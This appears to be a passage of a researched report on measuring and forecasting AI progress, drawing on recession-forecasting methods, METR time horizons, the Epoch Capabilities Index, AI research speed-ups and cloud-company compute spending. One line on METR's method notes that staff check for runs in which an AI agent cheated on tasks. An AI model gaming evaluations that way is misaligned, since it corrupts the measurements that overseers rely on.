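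Forecasters can combine any indicators they like with their own judgement. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared average private forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years.

The hit rate is the share of recessions that forecasters predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of years without a recession for which they predicted one. The table gives both rates and the share of predicted recessions that happened, all calculated from the counts that An and colleagues report.

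| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted | Hit rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 3% | 8 | 0.7% | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 9% | 18 | 1.6% | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 55% | 27 | 2.3% | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 77% | 33 | 2.9% | 78% |

The five recessions that forecasters predicted early all came in the later part of the sample. Before the Great Recession of 2008–09, they had predicted none of 70 recessions by the previous April. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

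Growth forecasts made in April of the year before were hardly informative. Recessions occurred in 11.7% of all country-years, and in 11.4% of those for which forecasters had predicted growth. For forecasts made in October of the year itself, the second figure fell to 3%. Much of that improvement is unsurprising, because most of the year is over by October, but forecasters still missed 35 recessions.

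The scoring is a little harsh on forecasters. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a recession will usually still publish a positive growth figure, because growth is more likely. An and colleagues found that forecasts for recession years started to drop below the average in the middle of the preceding year. Forecasters had noticed that something was wrong but revised their numbers too slowly. In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%, nearly six percentage points too high.

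The failure could be due to poor information or poor incentives. Data arrive late, models handle extreme events badly, and a forecaster may lose more reputation from a false alarm than she would gain from a correct warning. An and colleagues found that excluding recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference. They also found that forecasters underestimated booms, by about 1.5 points even in December of the boom year. They take this as some evidence that the problem is information, but the evidence is weak because a forecaster who fears standing out would avoid high forecasts as well as low ones. Epoch AI's forecast of AI developers' revenue was also too low, so in a fast-growing industry, underestimating growth may matter as much as missing a downturn.

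Chinn (2026) reports in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* that American forecasters expected GDP to keep growing, with a low probability of a fall. Given the record above, their forecasts are informative about the next few months but much less so about late 2027.

### Scoring a warning

Most indicators, like the Sahm rule, need a threshold, and a stricter one means fewer false alarms but more misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold.

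On a plot of hit rate against false alarm rate, a useless indicator gives a diagonal line, because any threshold that catches 40% of recessions also gives a false alarm in 40% of ordinary periods. A good indicator's curve bends towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and false alarms are few. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen period before a recession has a more worrying reading than a randomly chosen ordinary period. It is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one.

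Berge and Jordà applied this method to American business cycles in *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions* (2011). They found that several indicators did much better than chance, and that which ones worked best depended on how far away the recession was. This complicates any single index, since a series that is useful a year ahead may show low risk again by the time the recession starts, as Wright's model did in 2008.

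The best threshold also depends on how common recessions are and what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the chance of a recession, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, the expected cost is

$$p(1-H)M+(1-p)FA$$

which is lowest at the point on the curve where

$$\frac{dH}{dF}=\frac{(1-p)A}{pM}$$

If *p* is 15% and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 5.7 points of hits. If a miss is ten times as bad, 0.57 points is enough. People who agree about an indicator's accuracy can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it has given a signal.

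A good ROC curve doesn't guarantee that most signals are right, because neither rate depends on how often recessions occur. The postwar averages imply that a new one starts about every 75 months, or roughly a 15% chance in any year. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of recessions a year ahead and gives false alarms in 15% of other years. The chance of a recession after a signal is

$$\frac{0.15\times0.80}{0.15\times0.80+0.85\times0.15}=\frac{0.12}{0.2475}=48\%$$

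The indicator predicts four in five recessions, but slightly more than half of its signals would be false because years without a recession are much more common.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of recession after a signal | Chance after no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 4% |
| 15% | 48% | 4% |
| 30% | 32% | 5% |

A second signal from an equally accurate indicator would raise the chance from 48% to 83% if the two indicators' errors were independent, but the errors of recession indicators seldom are. For example, the LEI and the yield curve both signaled a recession in 2022 and 2023, but one of the LEI's ten components is a measure of the yield curve.

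### Why the indicators fail

An indicator's hit rate is hard to estimate because there have been very few recessions. If an indicator has predicted eight out of ten, its true hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, with 95% confidence. In the example above, that range alone would put the chance of a recession after a signal between 34% and 53%, and the false-alarm rate is uncertain too.

Researchers also choose indicators after seeing which ones worked. A worthless series with an even chance of being right about each of four recessions and four expansions has a 1 in 256 chance of being right about all eight. A researcher who searches a thousand such series should expect to find about four with perfect records. Stock and Watson's commercial paper spread may have been a chance find of this kind, although later studies that Hamilton cites found that credit spreads predicted economic activity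 well.

The economy also changes. Four of the LEI's components measure manufacturing, which accounts for a much smaller share of American jobs than when the NBER began studying business cycles. In early 2024 the Conference Board blamed the LEI's fall partly on weak manufacturing, while employment and income across the economy were still growing. AI is changing the economy again, and in July 2026 the Conference Board expected strong AI-related investment to support growth while consumer spending weakened. Only some of the LEI's components, chiefly capital goods orders and share prices, would show a fall in that investment early.

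The hardest problem is that people respond to warnings. Hamilton argues that if firms had foreseen a recession, they would not have built up inventory and hired workers they turned out not to need, and the Federal Reserve would probably have cut interest rates sooner. The recession might then not have happened. A warning that prevents a recession looks like a false alarm in the record, and the recessions that do occur are disproportionately those nobody expected.

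The argument that a forecast failed because people acted on it can excuse almost any failed forecast, so it needs evidence in each case. It does not fit the 2022 recession signal well, because the Federal Reserve kept raising interest rates until July 2023 and did not cut them until September 2024. Early cuts therefore cannot explain why no recession came. The argument is stronger for AI's physical limits, such as the forecast power ceiling that developers then set out to exceed.

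### The case for leading indicators

Leading indicators still have some value. From the late 1950s through 2021, the yield curve inverted before every American recession, with one clear false alarm in the mid-1960s. Choosing an indicator because it fit past recessions can't fully explain this record, because economists were already promoting the yield curve as a predictor by the end of the 1980s, and it inverted before each of the next four recessions. The last of those inversions is weaker evidence, since bond investors in 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic.

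Even the professional forecasters did better than chance. Of their 13 predictions of recession made the previous April, five came true, while random guesses would have been right about one and a half times, given how often recessions occur. But they predicted recessions far too rarely to catch many.

A signal that raises the chance of a recession from 15% to 48% is also useful to anyone who can take a small precaution. A company might delay a loan or keep more cash, but the signal would not justify closing a factory. The mistake in December 2022 was to conclude from such a signal that a recession would come and roughly when.

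The most promising leading indicators for AI are those that must come before installed compute regardless of what investors believe, such as chip orders and data centre construction. A fall in orders would be a meaningful warning about compute a year or two later, but nobody can yet attach a reliable probability to that warning. Growth in AI chip sales has slowed markedly only once since 2023, and an indicator tested against one event can only have a measured hit rate of zero or 100%.

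## Measuring capability and the pace of research

Economists can score an indicator because they agree on the reference series it should predict. For AI, the natural choice is capability, since that is what developers hope to get from more compute. Training compute alone would be misleading, as GPT-5 showed. A capability series has to stay comparable for years, but models improve so fast that tests soon become too easy. The two best-known public attempts at such a series are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

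### How METR measures time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in their successful attempts or, where METR has no reliable times, an expert's estimate. An AI agent attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores the results, and staff check for runs in which the agent cheated.

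METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length and *P* is the chance of success. *β* sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of length, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.6, the agent completes 86% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 1.6 hours, so using an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of about five.

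A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third.

| Model | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
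| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR changed its task set in January 2026, so the GPT-5 figure may not be strictly comparable with the others. The error bands are also wide. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours.

The old doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

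### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's index doesn't need human working times. It combines 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. In simplified form, Epoch AI's model of the score that model *m* gets on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, which lets Epoch AI place A and C on the same scale. Two models with no test in common can therefore still be compared, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

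The data determine only relative positions, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to anchor the scale, and it sets GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in fifteen months, or about 19 points a year. The score was also above the extrapolated trend for reasoning models that preceded OpenAI's recent Astra models.

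*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the index better-justified error bands. The 90% interval for GPT-4.5 extended about 2.3 points either side of its score. An error of that size matters a great deal when measuring progress over three months, but little over fifteen months.

### Has the trend changed?

Both series appear to have sped up. *METR Time Horizons* finds a break around 2024 in each, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, described earlier, also favoured a faster trend for reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a method for detecting such accelerations from benchmark scores. The method assumes that the slope changes on a single date, but real accelerations may be more gradual, as noted in the accompanying article. If they are, the estimated date depends partly on that assumption.

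*METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training on the results of a model's own attempts) makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute spending only while it is a small share of the total. The index showed no such slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

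*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Without such a unit, we can't say whether progress is accelerating or stalling. If three successive models score 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady. If the scores are squared to give 1, 4 and 9, progress appears to accelerate, although the models' ranking is the same.

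This objection matters more for AI than it would for recessions. A measure that only ranks levels of activity could date a recession, because a fall is still a fall on any scale that keeps the order. But it could not show when growth shifted between fast and slow, which is the kind of turning point AI has had so far. The objection applies less to the time horizon than to the index because hours are a real unit, although treating the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from one week to two is still a convention. A researcher can limit the problem by choosing a scale before seeing the data and keeping to it, but the result would still depend on that scale.

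### The pace of research

Capability scores measure the results of research. Since 2026, outside evaluators and developers have also tried to measure how fast research is progressing and how much AI contributes to it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure the pace of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

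The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
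| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, and the range across reasonable analyses is wider. The figure is lower when all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

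METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. At that share, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

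An experiment can isolate AI's effect better. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is close to the estimate for Anthropic as a whole, but the two figures measure different things, and the pilot used only one task, with an easily measured result.

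Comparing two models also avoids a problem that weakened METR's earlier trials, which compared work with and without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

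OpenAI publishes a more regular series. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the work of running finished models.

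The October and March figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents, not on a fixed test. Researchers may delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, which would exaggerate it.

OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind such measures, because research has many bottlenecks. If AI speeds up half of the work tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast.

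### Benchmarks and ordinary work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, though the two score about the same on the capabilities index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

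This is good evidence that a model can score high on the index without being a satisfactory researcher. It is weak evidence about pace, because a model could improve from 40% to 82% and still fall short on every task, leaving the number of tasks passed at zero. The test also covers only one organisation's work. Epoch AI would need to repeat it with the same tasks and standards before it could serve as an indicator of the state of AI progress.

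METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He uses index scores to estimate that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

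Part of the gap comes from how METR defines its measure. Its tasks have clear instructions and scoring, and its human times are for people new to the project. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so the same task would count as shorter in a company's data. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible as set. Suppose an agent has an 8-hour horizon on feasible tasks, with *β* at 0.6 as before, but 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must complete 94% of the feasible ones, so its 80% time horizon falls from 1.6 hours to about 20 minutes, a fivefold difference that is well short of 33-fold. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a measure of unsupervised work inside a company.

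The two kinds of data differ more on how long the horizon is than on how fast it is growing. With *β* at 0.6, a rise in success from 23% to 46% on tasks of a given length implies that the horizon grew 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling every four months. Naam finds that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October. Both results could be correct if agents improved on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

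### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the leading developers were getting disappointing results from their next large models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Many commentators concluded that progress in AI had stalled.

Some measurements supported them. Training compute had grown little since GPT-4 for most of the best models. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, later scored less than eight points above the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the capabilities index.

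But Epoch AI later dated the faster trend to September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, so the reports of a wall came about two months after progress sped up. The best score on the index kept rising, to 150 with GPT-5 and 174 with Fable 5.2. The reports were largely right about the returns to larger pre-training runs at the time, but the conclusion that AI as a whole had stalled was wrong.

Better use of the index in December 2024 would not have settled the argument. Suppose the best score had been rising by 8 points a year and the rate then doubled to 16. After three months, the best model would be 2 points above the old trend, which is within the error band for a single model such as GPT-4.5. After a year, it would be 8 points above. A shift of that size takes perhaps six months to a year to recognise, comparable to the NBER's delays in announcing peaks. Todd (2026) faced the same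 difficulty in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged that it was too early to tell.

### Faults in the measurements

A benchmark becomes saturated, and stops being informative, when most models score near the top. Epoch AI says this usually happens within one to three years. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *α* of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 170 scores 88%, and one at 190 scores 98%. An error of one percentage point in the score shifts the estimated capability by 0.4 points near 50%, but by about 6 points at 98%. A few faulty questions can therefore distort the comparison of the best models.

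Sarma and colleagues add that test questions often leak into training data, which raises scores without raising capability. They recommend private test sets and benchmarks with new questions every month. Unlike benchmark scores, economists' main data series have no ceiling, since output can always grow. The closest equivalent in economics is an income survey that records every income above a limit as the limit itself.

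METR's January 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the measured rate of progress rose. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours in February to 12. Forecasters who used the February figure were relying on data that was later revised, a familiar problem for economists who work with real-time data.

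Statistical agencies regularly replace the goods in a price index, and they keep the series continuous by pricing the old and new baskets for the same period. Epoch AI's index does something similar by linking benchmarks through models tested on both. METR can also run old models on new tasks, but only while developers still make those models available.

**METR's test has few long tasks.** Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Even after the January update, the set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model completes 6 of 12 long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 21% to 79%. With *β* at 0.6, that uncertainty alone would put the model's horizon between about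 a fifth of the estimate and nearly five times the estimate. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range, but only if the curve keeps the same slope for longer tasks.

Statistical agencies also face sampling error, and can usually reduce it by surveying more people. Reducing this error in AI measurements costs more as models improve. At $150 an hour, the rate METR once paid developers in its trials, having three people attempt a single 160-hour task would cost $72,000, and a hundred such tasks would cost over $7 million.

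**Unreleased models.** METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, all of which were public, and developers also use stronger models internally before release. Economic statistics have a partly similar gap because firms hide some activity from the authorities, but that activity is spread across many businesses, while the missing AI models include the most advanced ones. Public results therefore lag behind the frontier, and the lag grows when developers hold models back for longer.

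Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

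*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what readers of Anthropic's public report could miss about the pace of its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discusses what this meant for the company's safety threshold.

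Official American statistics have no close counterpart to this. Agencies publish on dates fixed in advance, and the firms that supply the data can't remove unwelcome results. The NBER's committee exercises judgement, as METR did, but anyone can check its decisions against public data. Agencies protect commercial secrets by publishing totals for whole industries. That would be harder for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that even a total could reveal a good deal about each.

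## Compute spending intensity

Compute spending intensity compares spending on AI computing with the income or output that must pay for it. Spending is easier to track than capability because listed companies publish their accounts every quarter, usually within about a month of the quarter's end, and spending figures don't saturate the way benchmark scores do.

### What each ratio measures

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on things that last, such as buildings and servers. Dividing it by revenue shows how much of each dollar of sales goes into expansion. This ratio ignores profit margins, so two companies with the same ratio may differ greatly in what they can afford.

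Dividing capex by operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, gives a better idea of financial strain. When the ratio passes 100%, free cash flow (the operating cash left after capex) is negative, and the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If capex grows at a continuous rate *g* and assets lose their value evenly over *L* years, then

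$$\frac{\text{capex}}{\text{depreciation}}=\frac{gL}{1-e^{-gL}}$$

If servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes, the ratio of capex to depreciation is 3.3 when capex grows 70% a year, 1.3 when it grows 10%, and 1 when it doesn't grow. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that this ratio has passed its dot-com peak. On this formula, that mostly reflects how fast spending has grown. A high ratio does point to a risk to profits, because if spending levelled off, depreciation on servers would catch up with it within six years.

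Capex as a share of GDP measures the burden on a whole economy and allows comparisons with earlier investment booms. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their own capex is a poor measure of how much they spend on it. For them, the useful ratio is compute spending divided by revenue.

### The cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table combines these figures with free cash flow from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

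| Company | Capex | Growth over a year | Free cash flow | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | −$33.5 billion | at least 170% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | −$9.1 billion | 121% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | $18.6 billion | at most 71% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | −$2.1 billion | 106% |

The ratios for Amazon and Microsoft are bounds because their capex figures include finance leases, which accountants treat like purchases even though the companies pay little cash at signing. Oracle reports on a different calendar. Tech Jack Solutions puts Oracle's free cash flow at −$23.7 billion by mid-2026.

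Epoch AI had forecast this crossing for around the third quarter of 2026 by extrapolating the five companies' combined capex, which was growing about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow, which was growing about 23%. The forecast was right about the group but less accurate for individual companies. It had predicted that Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

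A single quarter's ratio can overstate spending intensity. Alphabet's ratio would have been 108% without the $5.2 billion European fine it paid during the quarter, and the company was also stocking up on chips to sell. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. Over the past four quarters, the four companies in the table still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year before.

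Capex also rose as a share of revenue. Alphabet's capex was 40% of its $127.6 billion revenue (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), up from about 24% a year earlier. Meta's ratio rose from about 38% to 54%. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, spent $51.1 billion on capex, or 111% of its $46.0 billion revenue.

The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion. In February, the Council on Competitiveness' *Hyperscalers* (2026) estimated that spending by the five largest cloud companies was approaching 2% of GDP, more than double the 2023 share. By Epoch AI's broader measure, nearly $1 trillion a year is going into AI infrastructure worldwide, which is about 3% of American GDP but less than 1% of world output. World output may be the fairer comparison, since these companies build and sell in many countries.

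All of these ratios leave out some data centre construction. Meta, for example, is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they open. The other $33 billion, nearly as much as Meta's quarterly capex, will appear in other companies' accounts.

### The developers' compute bills

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives unusually good data on its compute spending. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. The revenue figure comes from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has published less, so the table compares its compute spending for the year with its annualized revenue in August.

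| Developer and period | Compute bill | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 151% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | about $3 billion | $4.7 billion | about 63% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $5.5 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 58% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | $13 billion | about 123% |
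| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | $40 billion | about 125% |

OpenAI's compute spending and revenue both roughly tripled, so its spending intensity barely changed. Anthropic's intensity fell by more than half in a year, even though its compute spending grew very quickly, because its revenue grew faster. Falling intensity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that scaling is slowing.

The rise in the third quarter is harder to interpret. Revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) treats the slowdown as news in itself. But Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute under short-term commitments, which the filing describes as significantly more expensive than long-term ones. If the premium was 50%, all of the quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion at long-term prices, or 49% of revenue,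 almost the same share as in the second quarter. The filing doesn't give the premium, and some of the second quarter's compute may have been short-term too. Still, a company that pays extra for compute at short notice probably has more demand than it can serve.

### Why money and compute grow at different rates

Chip sales and data centre records show how much physical capacity the money buys. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* tracks the computing power of chips sold, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* tracks how much developers spend on compute. The table lists both alongside the cloud companies' accounts.

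| Series | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow of the five cloud companies | 1.23-fold |
| Capex of the same companies | 1.7-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold |
| Computing power of the largest single site (doubling every seven months) | 3.3-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold |

Computing power is growing faster than capex mostly because computing is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly improvement in performance per dollar range from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold. At those rates, 1.7-fold growth in capex buys 2.2-fold to 2.6-fold growth in computing power, a range that includes the observed rate. Developers' computing bills are growing faster than total capex because developers are renting a larger share of the world's chips. Those bills are also revenue for the cloud companies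 that own the chips, so adding them to capex would count the same hardware twice.

Compute prices can also rise during a shortage, so spending can accelerate even when compute doesn't. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. After that increase, a developer that spends four times as much gets only about 3.1 times as much compute. Epoch AI also found that memory has grown from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63%.

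Compute bills also combine training and inference. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. If customers double their use of a finished model, the inference bill may rise sharply even if training compute stays the same. Inference hardware and software have also been improving quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work.

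A regular breakdown of compute by use would make spending far more informative about scaling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such a breakdown and gives a snapshot of the company's own compute use.

### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Past investment booms suggest how much of an economy's output can go into one technology. The historical shares below are rough estimates from economic history and industry statistics, reliable only to an order of magnitude.

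| Boom | Approximate peak share of GDP | Main difficulty in comparing it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 6 to 7% | Track and tunnels last for decades |
| American electric utilities, 1920s | about 1% | Excludes the motors and wiring that factories and households bought |
| American telecoms, 2000 | about 1.2% | Includes ordinary telephone and mobile networks |
| AI and cloud computing, 2026 | 2.3 to 3% of American GDP | Includes foreign sites, imported chips and some spending unrelated to AI |

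*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) says that railway mania investment was similar to AI investment relative to the size of the economy. If the usual estimates are right, that understates railway investment by a factor of two or three. AI investment has already overtaken that of the telecoms boom relative to the economy, and may have done so relative to cash flow. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that capex would take about 92% of the cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, a higher share than in the dot-com boom.

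These booms peaked at between about 1% and 7% of GDP, so we can't infer from them a share at which investment has to stop. Britain's experience shows that an economy can briefly devote much more than 3% of its output to one technology. AI investment has already passed the telecoms peak as a share of GDP, so a forecast that used that peak as a ceiling would have been wrong.

Servers complicate the comparison because they wear out or become obsolete quickly, while a finished railway track could be used for decades with relatively modest maintenance. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment. If this equipment lasts six years, as the company assumes, Alphabet will have to replace all of it by the early 2030s to maintain the same capacity.

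### Does intensity lead or lag?

There are too few turning points for a proper test, but total capex gave the wrong signal at the start of the boom in 2023, and the ratios built on it would have too. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the cloud companies' capex falling from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rising 56% in 2024, even though Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. The series includes only total capex, which can fall when a company cuts spending on warehouses or offices while buying more AI chips.

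Companies also sign orders and leases before the spending appears in capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, together more than five times its planned capex for 2026. A fall in new commitments would therefore be an earlier warning of a slowdown than a fall in capex.

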